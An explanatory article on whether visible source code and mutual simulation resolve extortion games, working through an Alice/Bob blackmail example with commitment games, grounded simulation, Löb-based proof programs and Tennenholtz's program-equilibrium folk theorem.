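# Whether visible source code and perfect mutual simulation resolve threat games between agents

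## What is a threat game, and why might visible source code settle it?

A threat game is a game in which one player can commit to an action that hurts both players unless the other gives in. Blackmail and ransom have this form, and so do some ultimatums between states. Since the 1950s economists and military strategists have studied threats with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of that work concerns what each side believes, because a victim rarely knows whether a blackmailer will carry out his threat, and a blackmailer rarely knows whether the victim will give in. Two computer programs might avoid this uncertainty, since each could read the other's source code and run a copy of it to see how it will act. That could end threats, because nobody gains by threatening a program that is sure to refuse. It could equally make every threat succeed,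 since a victim that knows the harm will follow a refusal does better to give in.

Tobias Baumann gives a small example of such a game in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Both care only about their own money and value every dollar equally, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as losing $1,000 for certain. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, the result is a carried-out threat, which leaves both of them worse off than if he had paid or if she had never made the threat.

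Only some conditional demands are extortion. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *extortion and trade negotiations*, compares each outcome with a default in which nobody makes a threat. For a demand to be extortion, the victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the default. Alice's demand meets all of these conditions. A seller who threatens to walk away from a low offer isn't extorting the buyer, because walking away leaves the buyer no worse off than before they met.

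### Why a bare threat fails

Suppose first that Alice and Bob each pick an act without seeing the other's choice. Alice either presses or does not, and Bob either pays or keeps his money. The table gives the change in wealth for Alice, then for Bob.

| Action game | Bob keeps his money | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice does not press** | 0, 0 | 1,000, −1,000 |
| **Alice presses** | −500, −10,000 | 500, −10,000 |

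(If Alice takes the $1,000 and presses anyway, she ends up $500 ahead, and Bob loses the payment along with the $9,000 he had left.)

The standard tool for such a table is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. Pressing makes Alice $500 poorer in both columns, so she does not press in any equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. Bob then has no reason to pay, so the only Nash equilibrium is the top left cell, where nothing happens.

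Real blackmailers, however, announce what they will do *if* the victim refuses, rather than choosing an act in advance. Suppose, then, that Alice threatens, Bob pays or refuses, and Alice then decides whether to press. This version does have a Nash equilibrium in which Bob pays. Alice plans to press if Bob refuses, so Bob is better off losing $1,000 than $10,000. Alice loses nothing by planning to press, because Bob pays and she never has to do it.

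Game theorists have a stricter test that rules out this equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points the players expect never to reach. Once Bob has refused, pressing costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing, so she will not press. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he refuses. Alice can work that out too, and sees that her threat is not credible, meaning that Bob has no reason to believe she will carry it out.

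According to *Credible commitments*, a set of notes from the University of California San Diego, a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. The trouble is that a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, and by then doing so is no longer any use.

An audience can change this. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an extorter with twenty targets may want one of them to resist, because punishing that one persuades the other nineteen to give in. Alice has one target and no audience, so she gets nothing in return for her $500.

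### Ellsberg on blackmail

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an early analysis of the problem in a 1959 lecture at the Lowell Institute in Boston, which RAND reprinted in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In the reprint, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. Ellsberg argued that threats are normally implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener and even be irrational. He listed four ways to overcome this: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational and perhaps really be so, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler.

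A threat can work even if the victim isn't certain it will be carried out. Bill Casselman, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, shows why in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, using a case from the lecture. In December 1958 an elderly woman in New York passed a bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that she would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. Casselman sets the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. The expected damage from resisting is 100 times the probability that she means it, so he should comply whenever that probability exceeds 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

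Paying would cost Bob $1,000 and a carried-out threat would cost him $10,000, so his critical risk is 1/10. Alice only has to convince him that the chance she will press the button is greater than one in ten. On the subgame perfect analysis, words alone cannot convince him even of that, which is why binding comes first on Ellsberg's list.

### The commitment game

A commitment is a binding choice of how to act, possibly depending on what the other player does. Alice might connect her button to a machine that presses it at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, and throw away the key. She has then made her only decision before Bob answers. Bob has a policy, which is either to pay if Alice threatens him or to refuse.

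| Commitment game | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice binds herself to press unless Bob pays** | 1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 |
| **Alice does not bind herself** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes. In one, Alice binds herself and Bob pays. She would lose $1,000 by giving up the threat, and he would lose a further $9,000 by refusing. In the other, Bob would refuse to pay, so Alice leaves him alone. Binding herself would cost her $500, and Bob already has his best possible result.

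Bob can deter Alice without being certain to refuse. If he refuses with probability *q*, Alice's commitment brings her $1,000 with probability 1 − *q* and costs her $500 with probability *q*, an average of 1,000 − 1,500*q* dollars. That average is zero or less when *q* is at least 2/3, so every such policy deters her and gives another equilibrium without a threat.

But if Alice leaves Bob alone, he gets the same amount whether his policy is to refuse or to pay, and if she has already bound herself, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. A policy of refusing therefore helps him only if it changes her choice, so she has to know of it before she binds herself. Alice's commitment likewise earns her nothing unless Bob knows of it before he settles on his answer. Whoever visibly binds first gets the outcome he or she prefers, and the table does not show who binds first.

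Targets do try to bind themselves. A government can announce that it never pays ransom, so that paying would damage its reputation as well as cost it money. Baumann cites the United States as an example. But a public pledge is evidently much weaker than a machine without a key. According to Baumann, the major Western powers all signed a G8 pledge against ransom payments, and only the United States and Britain have kept it.

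How sure each player has to be depends on the sums at stake. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an earlier post by Baumann, uses the same example to work out when extortion is attractive. It considers three ratios: the threatener's possible gain to her possible loss (1,000 to 500), the target's loss from paying to his further loss if he refuses and the threat is carried out (1,000 to 9,000), and the harm to the target to its cost to the threatener (10,000 to 500). Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if the first and last ratios are above 1 and the middle one is below 1. The two probabilities already worked out follow from these ratios. Alice's threshold is the demand divided by the sum of the demand and her cost of pressing, and Bob's is the demand divided by the harm. The table applies them to Baumann's variations on the example.

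| Variation | Chance of refusal that deters Alice | Chance of harm above which Bob should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67% | 10% |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 17% | 10% |
| Alice demands only $10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Bob can hit back, at a cost of $2,000 to Alice and $1,000 to himself | 29% | 9% |

Bob can easily accept a tiny demand, but Alice gains so little from it that a 2% chance of refusal is enough to deter her. A huge demand is worth the risk to her even if Bob will probably refuse, though it also gives him much better reason to refuse. Retaliation protects Bob mainly by leaving Alice worse off when her threat fails.

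People often liken threat games to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, nothing changes if both swerve, and a crash costs each of them 10. Both games have two stable outcomes in which one side gives way, and both end in disaster if neither side does. But they differ in two ways. Chicken is symmetric and a driver can come out ahead, whereas Bob has no button and can at best end up where he began. Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, so they crash in one game out of a hundred on average. The commitment game has no such equilibrium. If there is any chance that Alice has bound herself, Bob does strictly better by paying than by refusing, so in equilibrium he always pays. Alice can therefore end up carrying out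 her threat only if the two act on different equilibria, she on the one where Bob pays and he on the one where she leaves him alone.

### Programs that read each other

If mismatched expectations cause the harm, letting the players see each other's plans seems to be the solution. The cleanest model of this is a program game, in which each player submits a computer program, each program receives the text of the other, and the programs then choose the actions. As long as the code shown is the code that will run, Alice no longer needs a machine to bind her, because her program is her commitment and Bob's program can read it.

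This removes the guesswork behind the percentages above, because Bob's program determines whether Alice's program will press instead of estimating a 10% risk. Whether a demand is worth making then depends on whether the target will pay, not on the size of the stakes. Some of Ellsberg's techniques also stop working. A blackmailer who only appears irrational gets nothing from a victim who can read his code, but one who really has bound himself is more convincing than any blackmailer in Ellsberg's lectures.

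In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann asks whether there is a clear solution to this extreme case, in which agents have visible source code and can simulate each other perfectly. The post is undated, but he published it before his post on surrogate goals, a proposal for diverting threats onto something the target does not really value. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, dates the later post to 2017 in its reading list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, so Baumann's question goes back to 2017 at the latest. The Center also carried a notice of that later post on its site as *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018).

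He had some reason to hope for a clear answer, since researchers had already found one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Programs that can read each other can sustain cooperation there, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. But both players in that game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, and visible code gives them a way to reach it. Alice and Bob disagree about which of the two stable outcomes in their game is better. She prefers the one in which he pays, and he prefers the one in which she leaves him alone.

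Baumann gives an argument for each side. In the argument for Bob, he does not give in, and Alice correctly predicts this, sees that she has nothing to gain, and makes no threat. In the argument for Alice, she verifiably commits to pressing the button, and Bob predicts that she will and decides to pay. Baumann finds the second argument just as plausible as the first and concludes that "there is no obvious solution even in this special case". He also thinks it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides helps the threatener or the target. Where only one side can predict, he reports an argument that the advantage goes, oddly, to the player who predicts worse. His later list of open problems, *Research priorities for preventing threats*, still includes the best strategy for extortion with visible source code.

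Each argument is valid given its assumption, but they reach opposite conclusions because each treats one player's policy as fixed and lets the other player adapt to it. A program can be unresponsive or responsive. An unresponsive program follows the same policy whatever the other program's code is. Bob's could be "refuse every demand", and Alice's could be "press unless Bob pays", which reacts to the payment but is the same regardless of how Bob's program works. A responsive program acts on what it learns by reading or simulating the other. Alice's could be "check whether Bob would pay, and threaten him only if he would", and Bob's could be "check whether Alice will really press, and pay only if she will".

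The argument for the target assumes that Bob's program ignores Alice's code while hers responds to his, so she leaves him alone. The argument for the threatener assumes the reverse, so Bob gives in. In both cases, the player whose program ignores the other's code does better. Baumann seems to have noticed this oddity, since he remarks elsewhere in the post that a "dumb" strategy of never giving in might be a good one.

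Both players can commit to a strategy that ignores the other's code. If Alice submits "press unless Bob pays" and Bob submits "refuse every demand", the threat is carried out even though each program could have read the other. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann hopes that perfect prediction might at least abolish carried-out threats, whichever side wins, because a threatener who foresees payment never has to do the harm, and one who foresees refusal never makes the threat. That holds only if the threatener acts on the forecast. A reader commented under the post that an agent could commit to threatening regardless of the other side's commitments, and make this credible by declining to read the other's code. A target could commit to refusing in the same way.

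In the remaining pairing, both programs are responsive, which is the case that "perfect mutual simulation" most naturally describes. Alice's program runs Bob's to determine whether he would pay. During that run, Bob's program runs Alice's to determine whether she would press. Her simulated program then starts another simulation of his, and as written, neither program ever chooses an action.

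## Can two programs simulate each other without running forever?

Alice's and Bob's responsive programs get stuck because each copy in the chain of simulations waits for an answer from the one below it, and there is no lowest copy to give one. A faster computer gets further down the chain but still never finishes. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues decided against simulation in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* because of this infinite regress.

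A time limit ends the regress, but not in a useful way. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that simulates its opponent for one second and defects (betrays the other player) if it has no answer by then. When two such programs meet, each one's time runs out before that of the copies it is simulating, because its clock started first, so it defects without a result. The same thing would happen in the commitment game. If Alice's program defaults to committing and Bob's to refusing, she carries out the threat every time, just as she would if neither program had simulated the other.

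### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a better way to stop. Grounding is a rule that makes a program stop simulating with a small probability and take a preset default action. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has two steps:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

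If both players submit this program with *e* = 0.1, each copy in the chain has a one-in-ten chance of stopping. The chance that the chain is still growing after *n* levels is therefore 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 35% after ten levels and about 0.5% after fifty. This chance shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. On average they run (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, which is 9 when *e* is 0.1 and 99 when *e* is 0.01.

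The copy that stops cooperates, and so does each copy above it, so both players cooperate however long the chain was. These repeated calls are rather wasteful. Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested a shortcut in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan. A clever compiler could draw the depth of the chain at random, take the default action of whichever program stops there, and apply the two programs' response rules in turn until it reaches the top.

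The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the rounds correspond to levels of simulation, and the players act only once.

The grounded program is also safe to submit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version of the game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player who always defects against the grounded program gets 4 if the program stops at once and 1 if it simulates, an average of 1 + 3*e*. This is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as *e* is at most 2/3. Two grounded programs then form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

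### What grounded programs can achieve

With three players, the original design can run forever. Each copy would have to simulate two opponents, so new simulations would start faster than old ones stopped. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if *e* is 0.1, such programs have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever halting.

The repaired design fixes the depth before any simulation starts. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below *e*. If the count is zero, it takes its default action. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every copy then has a smaller count than the program that called it, so they all stop at the same number in the list. The copies repeat one another's work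 so often that for small *e* the average running time is still infinite, but it becomes finite if the programs store and reuse their results. The new design also lets a program respond to everything that happened at lower levels, whereas a program in the old design could respond only to the opponent's last move.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all players receive the same list, grounded programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. If each player has a private list instead, grounded programs can't always sustain these outcomes.

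Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can hire lawyers and force an even split of 9 each, but a single lawyer can't stop a runaway. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off on three quarters of its possible lists. The other two programs simulate it using their own lists, so in each simulation it runs off three quarters of the time, independently of the other simulation and of what it really does. As a result, often only one of them hires a lawyer. The first pirate averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others punish him by running off too, he still averages about 10.66. They also prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely on simulation alone can keep all three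 pirates cooperating, except programs that punish an opponent by never halting.

Private randomness also matters with two players. In another of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, who receives double. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4. The grounded programs with private lists can't sustain the outcome in which the first player sends the money and the second returns $4, but an asymmetric pair of programs can. The second player's program always returns $4 without simulating anything. The first player's program simulates it twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4.

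The first player's program runs two simulations because, with only one, the second player could profit by submitting a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. That program would receive the money three quarters of the time and average $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. A second simulation lowers that average to about $1.69. Even a perfect simulation of a program that randomises gives only one sample of its behaviour, and the program may do something else when it plays for real.

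### Proving instead of simulating

A program can also reason about another program's code without running it. LaVictoire and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma program that cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode both programs and proofs. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a version that checks every possible proof up to *k* characters long. They call it DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

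DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, provided *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like the infinite regress again. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

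The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It says that if a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. A consistent system can prove that condition only for particular statements, so it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. A proof that both programs cooperate would therefore make them both cooperate. Because this follows from the code, the proof system can prove "if it is provable that both programs cooperate, then they do". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

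The theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combined with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate.
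3. Step 2 shows that if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is just what S says, so S now has a proof.
4. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

One finite proof thus covers both programs, and neither has to wait for the other. The programs need not be identical. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the argument still works if they are written in different programming languages. Oesterheld showed that DupocBot and the grounded program also cooperate with each other.

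Each method has drawbacks. A proof search that tries every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially more time as the proof gets longer, although Critch and colleagues note that a program could simply try the right proof first. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while running one is easy.

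### DupocBot against CupodBot

How two such programs act depends on what they try to prove. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other even though each cooperates by default, by the same argument as before with the two actions swapped.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two play each other, but they couldn't prove it. The natural approach is to argue that mirror-image programs must take opposite actions, and then to rule out the case in which DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. The second step is easy because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. The first step had a gap because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't swap them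 inside its proof checker, so a statement and its mirror image might have proofs of different lengths.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for every *k* in a proof system where the two actions stand for the numbers 0 and 1 and the axioms leave open which is which. Swapping the actions therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. As a result, the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. The team checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it.

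In this match, DupocBot defects, but CupodBot fails to prove it despite being able to read all of DupocBot's code. DupocBot defects only because its own search for a proof fails. To predict that, CupodBot would have to prove, in at most *k* characters, that no suitable proof of up to *k* characters exists.

Duclaux and colleagues give a simple example of a true prediction that no search within a given limit can prove. Their program searches up to that limit for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed within the limit, the program would find it and cooperate, making the proved statement false. So there is no such proof within the limit, and the program defects. For some other pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

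None of these programs refers to payoffs, so their results also apply to the commitment game. Suppose that for Alice, "cooperate" means "commit" and "defect" means "leave Bob alone", and that for Bob, "cooperate" means "pay" and "defect" means "refuse". If both programs search up to the same large *k*, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Bob refuses unless he can prove that Alice commits | Bob pays unless he can prove that Alice leaves him alone |
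|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves Bob alone unless she can prove that he pays** | Alice commits and Bob pays | Alice leaves Bob alone, though he would have paid |
| **Alice commits unless she can prove that Bob refuses** | Alice commits, Bob refuses, and she carries out the threat | Alice leaves Bob alone, and he would have refused |

The top left cell is perhaps the most surprising, because Bob pays even though Alice threatens only if she is certain to be paid and he refuses unless he is certain that the threat is real. Each program searches for a proof about what the other will do, as two DupocBots do. The bottom left cell is equivalent to DupocBot against CupodBot. Each player defaults to the action they most want the other to give in to, and Alice always presses the button.

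### A grounded threat game

The commitment game can also serve to illustrate grounding. Suppose both players submit responsive, grounded programs with the same stopping probability *e*:

- With probability *e*, Alice's program commits. Otherwise it simulates Bob's program, and commits only if the simulated Bob pays.
- With probability *e*, Bob's program refuses. Otherwise it simulates Alice's program, and pays only if the simulated Alice commits.

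Let *a* be the probability that Alice commits and *b* the probability that Bob's policy is to pay. Alice commits if her program stops at once or if it simulates a Bob who pays, so *a* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*. Bob pays only if his program simulates an Alice who commits, so *b* = (1 − *e*)*a*. Solving these equations gives *a* = 1/(2 − *e*), and the probability that Bob refuses, 1 − *b*, is also 1/(2 − *e*). Each program therefore produces its default, committing for Alice and refusing for Bob, slightly more than half the time.

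The probability that Alice commits and Bob refuses is 1/(2 − *e*)² if the programs use independent random numbers, or about a quarter when *e* is small. If they share their random numbers and so stop at the same depth, the probability is 1/(2 − *e*), or about a half. The table gives rounded figures for *e* = 0.01.

| Outcome | Independent randomness | Same depth |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits, Bob refuses (carried-out threat) | 25% | 50% |
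| Alice commits, Bob pays | 25% | 0% |
| Alice leaves Bob alone, and he would have refused | 25% | 0% |
| Alice leaves Bob alone, though he would have paid | 25% | 50% |

Sharing makes things worse, as the results from depth 0 upward show. At depth 0, both programs take their defaults, so Alice commits and Bob refuses. At depth 1, Alice's program simulates the depth-0 Bob, who refuses, so she leaves him alone. Bob's program simulates the depth-0 Alice, who commits, so he would pay. At depth 2, Alice commits because the depth-1 Bob would pay, and Bob refuses because the depth-1 Alice leaves him alone. The pattern repeats, so Alice carries out her threat at every even depth. Each program correctly simulates its opponent at the next lower depth, but the real opponent runs at the same depth as the program and does the opposite of what the simulated one does.

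This problem never arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both programs have the same default and copying leaves it unchanged. In the threat game, the two defaults belong to different outcomes, but there is no conflict if only one program has a default. Suppose Alice's program has one and Bob's always simulates. Every chain of simulations then ends with a copy of Alice's program that commits. The copy of Bob's program above it pays, and this pattern repeats to the top, so Alice commits and Bob pays with probability 1. If only Bob's program has a default, he refuses with probability 1 and Alice leaves him alone.

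Between these extremes, the player whose program stops more often tends to get the outcome they prefer. If Alice's program stops with probability 0.1 and Bob's with probability 0.01, she commits about 92% of the time and he pays about 91% of the time. If Alice's program always stopped at once, it would be the unresponsive program that always commits, and Bob would pay 99% of the time. Bob could gain in the same way by always refusing. So the two grounded programs aren't a program equilibrium, and if both players switch to unresponsive ones, Alice carries out the threat every time.

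Grounding ends the regress, but it doesn't determine who should give in. The simulation starts from a default action and applies the two programs' response rules in turn, and someone has to choose that default before the programs run.

It also doesn't let each program predict what the other will actually do. With independent randomness, Alice's program could work out the exact probability that Bob will refuse, 1/(2 − *e*), but not whether he will refuse this time. As Oesterheld told Filan, a simulation that uses one player's private random numbers can differ a good deal from what the other player's program then does.

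The programs could not solve this by giving each other their actual random numbers. Alice's program would run Bob's with the numbers he will really use, and his would run hers with her real numbers. The next copy of Alice's program would then have exactly the same inputs as the original, so the cycle would repeat forever unless one of the two programs stopped on its first number. Grounding works only because each copy draws new numbers or starts further along the list, which is also why a copy can act differently from the program it is meant to predict.

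## Which outcomes are equilibria when both programs can be read?

Whether the programs simulate each other, search for proofs or do neither, each player has to decide which one to submit. A program game treats that decision as a game in its own right. It starts from a base game, such as Alice and Bob's action game, in which functions *u*₁ and *u*₂ give the players' payoffs for every pair of actions. Each player submits a program from a permitted set. Program *p*₁ receives the text of *p*₂ and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, and *p*₂ does the same with the text of *p*₁. Player *i* then gets

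*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)).

The pair (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. This means that *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) is at least *U*₁(*p*, *p*₂) for every permitted program *p*, and the same holds for player 2. All permitted programs must halt when run against each other. The programs need not calculate what is best for anyone, because the players have done that before submitting them.

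Oesterheld told Filan that the idea of program equilibrium dates from about 1984 and that researchers have reinvented it about three times since. Cooper and colleagues list a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee, a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2013), credit Howard with introducing the idea. The name and the standard formal treatment come from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz started from the computer pioneer John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

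*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the model from programs to any "commitment device", such as a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. It also explains why a device should respond to the other player's device and not to their action. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The contradiction disappears if each advertisement must instead name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

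Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against this program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

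The same trick works in any game, and it can support many outcomes besides cooperation. A player's minimax value is the highest payoff they can secure when the other player tries to minimize it. Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some pair of strategies in the base game produces it and it gives each player at least their minimax value.

To support an outcome that gives each player at least their minimax value, both players submit the same program. If the other program is a copy, each program plays its player's part of the outcome. Otherwise, it punishes the other player with the strategy that holds them to their minimax value. A player who deviates therefore gets at most that value, so they can't gain by deviating.

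In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax value. Each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees this value whatever the other does. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by submitting a program that ignores the other program's source code and plays that strategy.

The exact set of equilibrium outcomes depends on whether the programs or the players randomise. In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a single program without randomising over programs. The programs can output probabilities, and each then draws its action independently. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the devices are deterministic and the players randomise when they choose a device. This allows the two actions to be correlated, as if the players had tossed a coin together.

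The devices can select a pair of actions at random without a trusted coin. Each device contains a plan and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add their numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to select the actions. As long as one player picks a number at random, the remainder is random too, so neither player can bias it.

Players can do much better with a joint lottery than by randomising independently. In one of their examples, two players fight over a prize worth 10. A player who fights alone gets all of it, two fighters average 2 each, and if both give way, neither gets anything. The best equal result under independent randomisation is an average of 3.125 each, compared with 5 each under a joint lottery over who gives way.

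*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proves a similar theorem for players who have secrets, such as the strength of an army. The players' devices reveal a secret only to devices in the agreed set, and punish any other device without revealing anything. Hidden information therefore doesn't necessarily rule out any equilibria.

### Three equilibria for Alice and Bob

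Alice's minimax value in the action game is 0, because the worst Bob can do to her is keep his money, and she can then avoid any loss by not pressing. Bob's minimax value is −10,000, because Alice can press no matter what he does. The folk theorem requires only that each player get at least their minimax value.

A single text can serve both players, because Tennenholtz's language lets a program check which player it is acting for. The following text supports payment:

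- If the other program is a copy of this one, do not press (when acting for Alice) or pay (when acting for Bob).
- Otherwise, press (when acting for Alice) or keep the money (when acting for Bob).

The other two equilibria in the table change only the first line. In the no-threat equilibrium, Bob's part becomes "keep the money". In the pointless-harm equilibrium, Bob pays and Alice's part becomes "press with probability 1/2". She then gets $1,000 half of the time and $500 the other half, an average of $750. Bob loses $1,000 or $10,000, an average of $5,500.

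| If both submit the text | Alice gets | Alice's best result from another program | Bob gets | Bob's best result from another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Payment | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Bob pays and Alice presses half the time | 750 | 0 | −5,500 | −10,000 |

All three rows are program equilibria, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The last is worse for both players than simple payment. Alice would prefer to take the money without pressing the button, but a program that did so would have a different text, and Bob's program would then keep the money. Bob would prefer not to pay, since Alice ruins him half the time anyway, but if he stopped, she would ruin him every time. Equilibria can therefore include harm that serves no purpose, even when each program can read the other perfectly.

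The first two outcomes, no threat and payment, can be sustained with simpler programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium in definite actions is also a program equilibrium if each player submits a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium action. The programs "never press" and "never pay" are therefore enough to sustain no threat. For payment, Bob can submit "always pay", as long as Alice's program presses if he submits anything else. Pointless harm requires both programs to punish. If Bob's program always paid, Alice would gain $250 by never pressing.

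These are three of many equilibrium outcomes. If Alice presses with probability *p* and Bob pays with probability *q*, she averages 1,000*q* − 500*p* dollars, which is at least 0 whenever *p* is no more than 2*q*. Bob can't average less than −10,000. Any combination where Alice presses at most twice as often as Bob pays is therefore an equilibrium outcome. At one extreme, Bob always pays and Alice always presses, so she gets 500 and he gets −10,000. Bob has no reason to stop paying because he would lose everything anyway.

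The theorem does exclude one outcome, in which Bob refuses and Alice presses every time. Alice would lose $500 and could do better with "never press". But in equilibrium she can still carry out the threat some of the time. If Alice always presses, and Bob pays half the time and refuses the other half, she breaks even and he suffers the harm each time he refuses. With a joint lottery, Alice can carry out the threat two times in three, if Bob pays and she holds off the rest of the time.

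Bob also can't protect himself by staying out of the program game. Kalai and colleagues call their devices voluntary because each player can choose to play the base game without any commitment. The other player's device can't detect which action such a player has chosen, but it can detect that the player has opted out, and punish that. Alice's device can therefore press if Bob submits no device.

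### What transparency changes

Whether visible code seems to help threateners or targets depends on the situation it replaces. In the action game without visible code, the only equilibrium is that nothing happens, which is also Bob's best possible result. None of the outcomes that visible code adds is better for him, and some, such as the extortion equilibrium, are worse.

Suppose instead that Alice already has a machine that visibly binds her to her threat before Bob answers, so he pays. Visible code then helps Bob, because Alice's program can read his before it commits and find that his program will refuse. There is now an equilibrium in which Alice makes no threat, as well as the one in which Bob pays.

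| Without visible code | Equilibrium outcome | What visible code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cannot bind herself | No threat | Payment, among others |
| Alice binds herself first and Bob then answers | Payment | No threat, among others |
| Both fix their policies without seeing the other's | Either | Neither of these, since both exist already |

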